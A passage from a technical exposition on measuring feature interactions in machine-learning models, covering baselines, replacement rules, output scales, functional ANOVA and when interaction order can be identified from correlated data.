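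Therefore, if the coefficient $m(S)$ is non-zero for even one input and one baseline, the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of $S$.

A coefficient of zero does not prove that two features never interact. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ as an example of a function that cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the pair's coefficient is 0. At the input (1, −1) with the same baseline, the outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the coefficient is −1. The first comparison misses the interaction because all four of its points lie in a region where the function is linear.

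Even with one baseline, checking the synergy functions at every input would show whether $f$ has interactions above order $d$. The synergy functions add up to $f$, so if all those above order $d$ are zero everywhere, $f$ is a sum of functions of at most $d$ features each.

### How the baseline changes the size

For the product $c\,x_1x_2x_3$, the alternating sum factorises and gives

$$m(123) = c\,(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)(x_3 - b_3).$$

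With $c = 1$ and the input (2, 2, 2), the output is 8. The highest-order coefficient is 8 with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), 1 with (1, 1, 1), 0 with (0, 0, 2) and −4 with (0, 0, 3). With the baseline (1, 1, 1), all eight feature sets, including the empty one, have a coefficient of 1, and these add up to the output. The sign of the highest-order coefficient changes whenever one baseline value moves from below the input to above it. An applicant's income could therefore have a positive interaction with two other features when the baseline is a poor applicant and a negative one when the baseline is a rich applicant.

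*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats some of these baselines as mistakes. Its example is $w(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ at the input (3, 4), where the output is $w$. With the baseline (2, 3), removing either feature makes the product zero, and only the pair has a non-zero coefficient, $w$. With the baseline (1, 1), the pair gets $6w$, the single features get $-4w$ and $-3w$, and the empty set gets $2w$. The Shapley values change from $w/2$ each to $-w$ and 0. In general, $r$ wrong baseline values can turn a single product into as many as $2^r$ terms.

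Ren and colleagues' remedy is to learn the baseline that explains the model with the fewest large coefficients. In a test on 100 randomly generated functions, the method recovered at least 98% of the correct baseline values. But the same simplicity rule defined the correct values, so the test shows that the search works but not whether the rule is right. If the rule is applied to a single input, setting the baseline equal to that input makes the coefficient of every non-empty feature set zero, which is useless. The method avoids this by summing over many inputs. In some models, no single baseline simplifies every term. In $x_1x_2 + (x_1 - 1)x_3$, for example, the first product needs $b_1 = 0$ and the second needs $b_1 = 1$.

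For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a neutral baseline rarely exists, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. The choice of baseline can also have a large effect for molecules. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains a classifier of small molecules using three baselines for the absent atoms: the average atom's features, all zeros and all ones. The standard deviation of $v$ was about 0.2 with the average and about 6.5 with all ones. The experiment tested a surrogate model, which reproduced the pair interactions less accurately with all ones (a cosine similarity of 0.72, against about 0.87 for the other two). It did not compare the interactions themselves across baselines, but there is little reason to expect similar magnitudes when the spread of $v$ changes thirtyfold.

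### Averaging over many baselines

Marginal replacement avoids relying on one baseline. It draws the absent values from a background distribution, usually a sample of the data, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[f(x_S, B_{N \setminus S})\big].$$

Because the Möbius transform is linear, the coefficient under marginal replacement is the average of the coefficients for the individual baselines, $m(S) = \mathbb{E}_B[m_B(S)]$. If every baseline gives zero, the average is also zero, and the limit on the order still holds. This argument requires replacement values to be drawn independently of the kept features, so conditional replacement, which infers absent values from the remaining ones, needs separate treatment when features are correlated.

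Three-bit parity shows how much averaging over a background can change the highest-order term. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of its three bits are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). One analysis uses an all-zeros baseline, and the other uses a background of all eight bit patterns with equal probability. By symmetry, the values depend only on the number of features.

| Number of features in the set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
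|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, all-zero baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $v$, uniform background | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $m$, all-zero baseline | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| $m$, uniform background | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With a uniform background, a single random bit makes the parity odd half the time. The average output doesn't change until all three bits are known, so only the three-way interaction has an effect.

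The coefficient of 1/2 is the average over eight baselines. The all-zero baseline gives the triple a coefficient of 4. Each of the other seven shares at least one bit with the input, so masking that bit changes nothing and the coefficient is 0. For the pair 12, the two baselines with zeros in both positions give −2 and +2, depending on the third bit, and these cancel. Both analyses find a third-order interaction, but parity appears as a pure three-way interaction only with the uniform background.

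#### Functional ANOVA

Marginal replacement leads to the functional ANOVA mentioned earlier, which statisticians used long before machine learning took up Shapley values. It defines each part of $f$ by averaging over the other features and subtracting the smaller parts:

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\big] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x).$$

If the features are independent, every non-empty part averages to zero and any two parts are uncorrelated. The variance of the model's output then splits into separate contributions:

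$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \sum_{S \neq \varnothing} \mathrm{Var}\, f_S(X).$$

If the three input bits are independent and uniform, the three-way interaction term of their parity is +1/2 or −1/2 at every input. Its variance is 1/4, which is the entire variance of the output.

Fumagalli and colleagues put both replacement rules in one framework by changing the distribution used for the average. A distribution concentrated on one point $b$ gives the fixed-baseline decomposition, and the data's own distribution gives the marginal one. In both cases, $m(S)$ for an input $x$ equals $f_S(x)$, so it describes the interaction at that input, while the variance of $f_S$ describes it across many inputs. For example, if $f = x_1x_2x_3$ and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the triple accounts for all the variance, but its coefficient at the input (0, 5, 5) is zero.

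They also prove that the two rules coincide when the features are independent, the function is multilinear (linear in each feature separately) and the baseline is the mean. On bits, parity equals the multilinear polynomial

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) + 4x_1x_2x_3.$$

The mean of each bit is 1/2, so the triple's coefficient is $4 \times (1/2)^3 = 1/2$, as before. A neural network that computes parity correctly on bits could output anything when its inputs are 1/2, so running it once on the average input can't reliably replace averaging its outputs.

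#### Too few background samples

In practice, the average comes from a finite sample. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how sample size affects the estimated interactions on a $k$-dimensional checkerboard, a continuous version of parity. Under uniform data, its only interaction is the $k$-way one. They estimated the value function with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples, and small samples produced spurious lower-order interactions. With enough samples, the estimate for three dimensions was precise. For seven dimensions, they could reliably detect the interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples.

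For the parity function of seven bits and an input of all ones, the highest-order coefficient is 64 with the all-zero baseline and 0 with each of the other 127 baselines. Its average over all 128 baselines is 1/2. A background sample of 100 random patterns has a 46% chance of missing the all-zero pattern, in which case the estimated coefficient is zero.

### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Most classifiers compute a score called a logit and convert it to a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Going back the other way, the logit is the log-odds, $z = \log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose the logit is

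$$z = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 3,$$

with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 1, 1). The logit has no interactions. The table shows what happens when the experimenter explains a different function of the same logit. The last three columns give the Möbius coefficients for each single feature, each pair and the triple.

| Output explained | None kept | One | Two | Three | Single | Pair | Triple |
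|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.05 | 1.74 | −0.74 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| Decision ($p > 1/2$) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The same model therefore has order one, two or three, depending on the output scale. The triple's coefficient is zero on the log-probability scale only because the logits happen to be symmetric around 0. On the probability scale, the triple has the largest coefficient in magnitude, twice the size of a pair's and opposite in sign, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. When feature 3 is absent, feature 1 adds 0.22 by itself and 0.46 if feature 2 is present, so their interaction is +0.24. When feature 3 is present, feature 1 adds 0.46 without feature 2 but only 0.22 with it, because the curve is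 flattening, so the interaction is −0.24. SII and BII average these two interactions and give each pair a score of zero.

This does not contradict the theorem about baselines, because the probability is a different function from the logit and is not a sum of functions that each depend on fewer than three features. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of an interaction separately for log-probabilities and log-odds.

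The distortion depends on how much of the curve the masks cover. If the weights are 0.2 instead of 2 and the constant is −0.3, the triple's coefficient on the probability scale shrinks almost 500-fold, to −0.001, while each single feature's coefficient is still 0.05. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports the same pattern for single-feature scores, which no longer differ between probabilities and log-odds when the overall variance is low. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) illustrates that when the variance is higher, even the ranking of the features can change between the two scales.

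#### Can a change of scale remove any interaction?

Geneticists face the same problem when they study interactions between mutations, which they call epistasis. The trait they measure may be a nonlinear function of an underlying quantity to which the mutations contribute additively. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) re-examined seven data sets with reported high-order interactions, estimating the nonlinear scale of each from the data and removing its effect. Five of the data sets had nonlinear scales, but statistically significant high-order interactions remained in all seven.

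Such a correction is meaningful only if it restricts the curves allowed, for example to increasing functions. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that a transformation of an additive quantity can always reproduce specific interactions. For three binary features, the additive score $x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3$ has a different value for each of the eight coalitions, so a lookup table applied to it can reproduce any value function.

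Some interactions survive any increasing transformation. If a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, as in parity, no such transformation can make the model additive. The running example passes an even stricter test. Replacing each output $v$ by $h(v)$ changes the triple's coefficient to

$$h(9) - h(5) - h(2) - h(0) + h(2) + h(0) + h(0) - h(0) = h(9) - h(5),$$

which is positive for every increasing function $h$. The three-way term in that model is therefore not an artifact of the scale.

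#### Which scale to use

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits because probabilities are inherently non-additive. Logits are a sensible default for studying how a classifier combines evidence. But a lender who wants to know how three facts together change the expected loss needs probabilities, and the coefficient of −0.48 is a real effect on that scale.

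With several classes, the raw logit of one class can also contain interactions that don't affect the prediction. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Suppose the logits of two classes are $2x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. Each contains a three-way interaction, but their difference is $2x_1$, so features 2 and 3 have no effect on the prediction. *How does this interaction affect me?* takes the class logit as its output, so its method could report such an interaction. The log-odds of the class, which Ren and colleagues use, do not have this problem.

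With a background distribution, it also matters whether we average before or after converting to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average log-odds. If the logit is 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average logit is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a logit of only 1.05. This difference can create interactions. In the additive model above, with uniform bits as the background, the triple's coefficient is zero if we average the logits, but 0.12 if we average the probabilities and then convert to log-odds.

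### Masked inputs unlike any real one

A Möbius transform is computed from $2^n$ model outputs, and only $v(N)$ comes from a real input. The others come from sentences with missing words, images with grey squares or loan applicants with impossible combinations of attributes. *InstaSHAP* (2025) observes that fixed baselines and marginal replacement both emphasise the model's algebraic form over the statistics of the data. That form also determines the model's outputs where it had no training data, so a highest-order term can be a real property of the network without affecting its output on any realistic input.

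Masking may also push predictions in a consistent direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled as a tumour. When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this effect, which they call missingness bias, by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. The measure is imperfect, because masks that hide a tumour should make "healthy" more common even without this bias, but they report that the shift persists when the masks avoid the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. In a related example from Fumagalli and colleagues, a sentiment model that scores text from −1 to 1 gave a fully masked review sentence a score of 0.54, so its "empty" input was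 far from neutral.

Ren and colleagues measured whether masking removes interactions or creates new ones. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, masked random cells and added up the absolute Möbius coefficients for the masked image. They then subtracted the total for white noise and divided the difference by the total for the original image. Lower ratios are better. They used 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10.

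| Replacement | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

On the digits, masking with zeros left more interaction than the original images contained. The mean was the best of the three simple replacements for digits but the worst for photographs, so a baseline that works on one data set may fail on another. The learned baseline's low ratios are less surprising, since its training penalised effects closely related to those being measured.

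Someone could also exploit the difference between masked and real inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that explanation methods generate. Interaction scores are computed from the same kind of inputs, so they offer no protection against this attack.

#### Correcting the outputs or masking less

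Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the bias by replacing the vector of class logits $z$ with $Wz + a$, where $W$ is a matrix and $a$ is a constant vector. This improved single-feature explanations in their tests, but the correction can do little about spurious interactions. The constant $a$ cancels in every alternating sum, so the new coefficients are $W$ times the old ones. If $W$ is invertible, a set with a non-zero coefficient for at least one class still has one after the correction, though perhaps for a different class.

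They found that the bias depends strongly on the share of features masked, and they recommend a separate correction for each share. Correcting this way can remove interactions, but it can also create them. For example, if the correction adds 1 to the output of an additive three-feature model only when all three features are masked, the triple's coefficient changes from 0 to −1. Anyone using such a correction to study interactions would need to check it on a model whose interactions are known.

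A simpler precaution is to measure a highest-order term with all the other features present, since its discrete derivative is the same in every context. For three words in a hundred-word review, this means masking at most three words at a time, whereas the Möbius coefficient uses inputs with at least 97 words masked. If the two results differ, the value function contains an interaction among more than three words, which may come from the model's normal behaviour or from its response to heavy masking. The result with little masking is then usually the better guide to how the model treats real reviews.

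### Reporting the sensitivity

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present a result that depends on it as canonical. They recommend that when two methods disagree, researchers first check that both explain the same output with the same division into features, then compare the replacement rules and baselines, and then measure the approximation error. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

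Readers need to know the baseline and whether another reasonable choice would reverse the result. A useful report would give the highest-order coefficient, with its sign, under several plausible baselines, along with the model's output for the fully masked input. The average over baselines is not enough, because coefficients with opposite signs can cancel. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (0, 1, 1), the baselines (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) give coefficients of −1 and +1, which average to zero. One clearly non-zero coefficient establishes that the model contains the interaction.

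Each new baseline requires more runs of the model, but a new output scale usually requires only arithmetic. The experimenter can save the class probabilities from each run and calculate from them the coefficients for probabilities, log-odds and decisions. With a background distribution, this works only if the outputs are saved individually, before any averaging.

Baniecki and colleagues ran such a check on CLIP, which matches images with text. They compared removing words, blocking the model's attention to them and substituting other tokens. Their score for recognising interactions changed by at most 0.05 in every setting. The overall result therefore seems to depend little on which method is used, although individual interactions may have changed more than the score did.

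Sometimes the purpose of the explanation determines the baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* studies the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. It therefore replaces absent information with the values of an accepted reference applicant, and explains the log-odds. The resulting interactions describe how the refused applicant differs from an accepted one. With the average applicant as the baseline, they would describe a different comparison, and the highest-order term could have a different size or sign.

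## Can the order of an interaction be identified when features are correlated?

The answer depends on what the investigator can observe. Someone who can run a hospital's risk model on any input can get its prediction for a patient on two drugs, even if no patient in the records took both. Correlation between the features does not limit such queries. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, a non-zero coefficient $m(S)$ still means that the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit at least one feature in $S$.

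It is harder to tell from the records alone whether the two drugs interact in their effect on survival. The records contain outcomes only for the combinations of features that occur, and formulas of different orders may give the same predictions for all of those combinations.

### Formulas that agree on the data

Suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every record. Then $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$ are equal throughout the data, so no analysis of the records can determine whether the true rule has order one or two. If the features are numerical, the product equals $x_1^2$, which still depends on only one feature. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) gives a three-way example in which $x_3 = x_1$ throughout the data, so $x_1x_2x_3$ equals the two-way function $x_1^2x_2$.

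The same problem can arise when every pairwise correlation is zero. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $x_3$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Then

$$x_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2,$$

so a first-order term equals a formula with a second-order term. Only four of the eight possible patterns occur, and the additive formula $c_0 + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + c_3x_3$ has enough free coefficients to match any four outputs. On these data, every function of the three features is therefore additive. For example, $x_1x_2$ equals $(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)/2$, and $x_1x_2x_3$ is always zero. Any two of the features are independent, so a table of correlations would give no warning.

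Even when no feature determines another, an interaction can be unidentifiable because some combination of features never occurs. If patients take either of two drugs or neither, but never both, a constant and two single-drug effects can match any three average outcomes. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to show how single-feature effects can absorb an interaction. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) gives a general rule for decompositions with a fixed baseline of zero. If two features are never present together, the data cannot identify any interaction that contains both, even if it also contains other features. A constraint on a total can have a similar effect. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) gives the example of three spins, each +1 or −1, that must add up to 1. Their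 product is always −1, so a three-way term is a constant.

Data that lack some feature combinations can still establish a minimum order, but not a maximum. If no sum of single-feature functions reproduces the outcomes on the observed combinations, any rule that reproduces them has order two or more. Now suppose one of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ binary features never occurs. The function that equals 1 on that combination and 0 on all others has order $n$, and adding any multiple of it to a rule does not change the rule's outputs on the observed combinations. With twenty binary features, ruling out a twenty-way term would therefore require records of all 1,048,576 combinations.

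Ferrere and colleagues analysed a classifier that used 22 categorical features of mushrooms. These features allow about $10^{14}$ combinations, but the data contained only 8,124 examples. Single-feature terms reproduced the classifier's probabilities on these examples almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 1$), but it could still have large interactions on unobserved combinations. For their classifier of poker hands, single-feature terms gave an $R^2$ of only 0.003, so its predictions require interactions even on the observed hands.

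### Conditional replacement

Marginal replacement draws the absent values without regard to the values kept. Conditional replacement draws them from the inputs that share the kept values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, the feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both have mean zero. The model does not use $x_2$, but $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so $v(2) = x_1$.

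| | none | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, marginal replacement | 0 | $x_1$ | 0 | $x_1$ |
| $v$, conditional replacement | 0 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $m$, marginal replacement | 0 | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $m$, conditional replacement | 0 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $-x_1$ |

Suppose $f = x_1$ and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. With conditional replacement, each feature receives the full output, and the pair receives $-x_1$ to cancel the double counting. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) works out the coefficients of a linear function of two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. For $f = x_1$, the pair's coefficient is $-\rho x_2$, which gets smaller as the correlation weakens.

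With more copies, the spurious terms reach higher orders. If ten features are all copies of $x_1$, then $v(S) = x_1$ for every non-empty $S$, which is the spam filter's value function multiplied by $x_1$. Every non-empty set therefore has a coefficient of $+x_1$ or $-x_1$, and the highest-order term has order ten, although the model uses only one feature. The earlier limit on the order fails here because keeping a feature that the model does not use changes the values drawn for the others. Enouen and Liu prove that whenever the data contain a correlation, some additive functions have interaction terms under conditional replacement.

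Conditional replacement can also hide an interaction. It uses the model's outputs only on inputs that occur, so two models that agree on those inputs have the same coefficients. For example, if $x_1 = x_2$ throughout the data, the model $(x_1 - x_2)x_3$ outputs zero on all of it, so every coefficient is zero.

#### Which replacement to use

The case for conditional replacement is that people usually care about how a model behaves on realistic inputs, while marginal replacement can produce impossible combinations. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model behaves well only on unnatural inputs, which would not work against exact conditional replacement. Conditional scores can also show that a feature the model ignores carries the same information as one it uses, which matters to a lender checking for proxies of a protected attribute.

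The case for marginal replacement is that it separates the model's computation from the correlations in the data. Fumagalli and colleagues show that it gives a linear model no interactions, however correlated the features are, whereas under conditional replacement correlations affect both the single-feature and the pair terms. Marginal replacement is also much easier to carry out. With many features, few records match a given set of values exactly, so conditional replacement usually requires a second model to estimate the missing values, and that model's errors affect the scores.

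There is a stronger case for using marginal replacement or a fixed baseline than conditional replacement to find the order of a model that one can query, because conditional replacement can both create and remove highest-order terms. Conditional scores instead measure what one can infer about the output from the features in realistic cases.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

There is another way to take the data's distribution into account without giving $f = x_1$ a spurious interaction. It keeps the functional ANOVA's sum of components but changes the rule that defines them:

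$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f_S(X_S)\, g(X_T)\big] = 0 \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g.$$

This condition is called hierarchical orthogonality. A pair's component must be uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, so it contains only what single-feature functions cannot explain. Two components may still be correlated if neither one's feature set contains the other's, as with $f_1$ and $f_2$. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to Charles Stone's 1994 work. In 2007, Giles Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem for dependent features. Hooker's solution is the set of components that satisfies the condition and whose sum has the smallest mean squared distance from $f$.

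If $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ has mean zero and is imperfectly correlated with $x_2$, then setting $f_1 = x_1$ and every other component to zero satisfies the condition. If the decomposition is unique, it must be this one, so the model has order one. More generally, *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves, under assumptions described below, that a function of the features in a set $A$ has nonzero components only for subsets of $A$. A sum of functions of at most $d$ features each therefore has no nonzero component above order $d$, which is also true with a fixed baseline.

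The method can still make a real interaction look small. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$, where each bit is 1 half the time and the bits have correlation $0 \le r < 1$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of each combination of bits. The condition requires the pair's component to average to zero for each value of $x_1$ and each value of $x_2$, so the component equals $c/p(x)$ when the bits agree and $-c/p(x)$ when they differ. The single-feature components cancel in the alternating sum of the four outputs, which is 1, so $c = (1-r^2)/16$. The pair's share of the variance of $f$ is then $(1-r)/(3-r)$, which falls from 1/3 at $r = 0$ toward 0 as $r$ approaches 1.

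| Correlation $r$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records in which the bits differ | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Pair's share of the variance | 33% | 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| $m(12)$ at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The function is the same in every column, but the records that distinguish $x_1x_2$ from an additive function become rarer as the correlation rises, and at $r = 1$ there are none. With a small sample, the pair's component may be too small to detect even when the correlation is well below 1.

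#### What uniqueness requires

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, prove that the decomposition exists and is unique if, for some fixed $M > 0$ and every division of the features into two groups $S$ and $N \setminus S$,

$$p(x) \ge M \, p(x_S) \, p(x_{N \setminus S}).$$

Each combination must occur at least $M$ times as often as it would if the groups were independent, for some $M > 0$. For the correlated bits, this holds with $M = 1 - r$, so it fails only at $r = 1$. The condition also fails for the exclusive-or data, where the pattern (1, 1, 1) never occurs. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* assumes a simpler sufficient condition, that the density stays between two positive constants on a box of possible values.

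Two correlated normal variables fail Chastaing and colleagues' condition because a very high value of one occurs with a very low value of the other too rarely compared with how often it would if they were independent. Il Idrissi and colleagues' weaker assumptions cover this case unless the correlation is perfect. These assumptions rule out perfect functional dependence, in which some features determine others, and a limiting form of statistical dependence in which functions of different feature sets become almost perfectly correlated.

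The decomposition's assumptions also allow data in which no patient takes both drugs, since neither drug determines the other. The decomposition is then unique, but the pair's component is always zero because single-feature functions alone can fit any outcomes in such data. The unique decomposition therefore describes the function on the observed data, but it may omit an interaction in the rule that generated the outcomes.

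Il Idrissi and colleagues also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that other conditions would give other decompositions. Hierarchical orthogonality suits questions about variation in realistic data, but the components it produces are not the only correct way to divide up the model.

Computing the components is harder than computing Möbius coefficients. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls it a difficult and open problem in practice, and uses the TreeHFD algorithm to estimate the components of decision tree ensembles from a data sample. The two papers by Ferrere and colleagues give explicit building blocks for categorical features and for continuous features on a box, which leaves only their coefficients to fit. In their experiments, first- and second-order components often captured most of the variance. Such results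 need cautious reading because correlation alone can shrink an interaction's share of the variance, as the table above shows.

### Checking whether the data can reveal an interaction

Kuskova and colleagues ask when a neural network trained on time series can recover a real interaction. Their network forecasts a target from the recent values of several other variables:

$$\hat{y} = \beta + \sum_j f_j(x_j) \prod_{k \in M_j} g_{jk}(x_k).$$

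Here $f_j$ is the effect of a source variable $j$. Each positive function $g_{jk}$, called a gate, scales that effect according to another variable $k$, called the modulator. For example, temperature may change the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone.

They prove two results about how recovery can fail. The first concerns dependent variables. Given $A(x_1) + B(x_2)$, let $h(x_1)$ be the average of $B(x_2)$ for a given $x_1$. Then

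$$A(x_1) + B(x_2) = \big[A(x_1) + h(x_1)\big] + \big[B(x_2) - h(x_1)\big].$$

Conditioning on $x_1$ attributes $h(x_1)$ to $x_1$, although this term is part of the other variable's effect. The same leakage gave $x_2$ a score in the conditional game.

The other result is that the data cannot separate the effects of two modulators that are exactly proportional. If $x_2 = \alpha x_1$ in all the data, the gates $e^{ax_1}$ and $e^{bx_2}$ multiply to $e^{(a + \alpha b)x_1}$, so only $a + \alpha b$ affects the fit. With $\alpha = 1$, the choices $a = 2, b = 0$ and $a = 0, b = 2$ fit equally well, although only $x_1$ is a modulator in the first and only $x_2$ in the second. More data with the same relationship would not show which is correct.

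#### The support conditions

Kuskova and colleagues also prove that the data determine the modulators and gates under certain conditions. Each source and its modulators must have positive joint density at every combination of values from their separate ranges. The gates and source effects must be continuous, and no source effect may be zero over a whole region. The terms for different sources must also be separable, so that no part of one can move into another without changing the total. Each gate must have a fixed average, because otherwise doubling the gate and halving the source effect would leave the term unchanged.

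Independence alone does not make the terms separable. If two sources share a modulator $x_3$, adding a function of $x_3$ to one term and subtracting it from the other leaves the forecast unchanged. Kuskova and colleagues handle shared modulators by using hierarchical orthogonality and keeping only the components that contain the source. This works only if no source also modulates another source's effect.

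These theorems assume the form of the interaction is known. On the order itself, Kuskova and colleagues note that when every combination of feature values can occur, no sum of lower-order functions can reproduce a genuine $k$-way function. They leave a full theory of when the order can be identified from data to future work.

#### Effective rank and the two-seed check

Before training, they measure how many directions the candidate variables effectively vary in. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the variables' recent values, the effective rank is

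$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For two variables with equal variance, correlation $\rho$ and one past value each, the effective rank is $2/(1+\rho^2)$. It falls from 2 at $\rho = 0$ to 1.10 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 1 at $\rho = 1$. In a simulation with two modulators and two past values of each, the effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54 as the correlation rose to 1. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, none of ten runs found the right modulators.

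A high effective rank does not guarantee that the order of an interaction can be identified, although a low one is a warning that it may not be. The three exclusive-or features have the maximum effective rank of 3, yet any interaction among them matches an additive function on the data. Effective rank also depends on the variables' units, so an analyst should standardise them first. For example, two independent variables with variances of 1 and 100 have an effective rank of only 1.02.

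After training, the two-seed check repeats the fit from a different random start and compares the strongest modulators. Disagreement between the runs is stronger evidence against the result's reliability than agreement is for it, because both runs may reach the same wrong answer, for example when the true interaction has a higher order than the network allows.

#### Three data sets

Kuskova and colleagues applied both checks to air pollution in Beijing, development indicators for 265 countries and other units, and the volatility of eight stock indices.

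| Data | Effective rank | Same top modulator in both runs | Lower forecast error than an additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 4.04 to 4.12 for ozone, below 3.02 for particles | yes | 6 of 8 cases |
| Development | 4.47 | no | no (1.26 against 1.19) |
| Volatility | 1.49 to 1.97 | 44% of the time | 1 of 4 cases |

At all four monitoring sites in the air-quality study, temperature was the strongest modulator of nitrogen dioxide's effect on ozone, with a score 2.0 to 59.3 times that of the runner-up. This ranking fits textbook chemistry. Kuskova and colleagues expected wind speed to be the strongest modulator of fine particles' effect on coarser ones, but it did not rank first at any site. They count this as a failed recovery that the lower effective rank predicted. However, dewpoint ranked first at three of the four sites, so the network may have found a real but unexpected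 modulator.

In the development data, investment was expected to modulate the effect of natural-resource income on economic growth, but only one run selected it; the other selected trade openness. The paper reports an effective rank of "4.47 of 4", which is impossible because the maximum is 4, so the claim that these data vary richly enough needs checking.

The volatility series had correlations as high as 0.94, and the strongest modulator was different for each of the four target indices. But within a single run, the strongest modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the second strongest. A large margin in one trained network is therefore poor evidence that the data support the interaction.

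Two runs are too few for a firm conclusion. With three candidates, as in the development data, two random choices would agree a third of the time. Runs can also disagree because of training problems. In a simulation where the data determined the answer, the gated network found the right modulators in 12 of 15 runs, and the three failed runs all used the same random seed. A network with unrestricted pair terms succeeded in all 15.

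The same check is useful for black-box models in general. Queries can measure the highest-order term of each trained network, even when the features in its training data are correlated. If one network has a large three-way term and another that fits equally well does not, the training data did not determine that term. Pérez-Reche concludes that identifying the underlying mechanism from observational data requires further assumptions, sufficiently detailed measurements over time, or interventions. For the two drugs, an intervention would be a trial that includes patients who take both.

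## How many model queries does a high-order interaction need?

An investigator who can query a model can test any combination of features, including those missing from the training data, but each test requires running the model. If the model has 20 features, measuring the interaction among all 20 takes 1,048,576 queries, while measuring the interaction among five of them takes only 32 if no larger interaction contains those five.

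### The minimum number of queries

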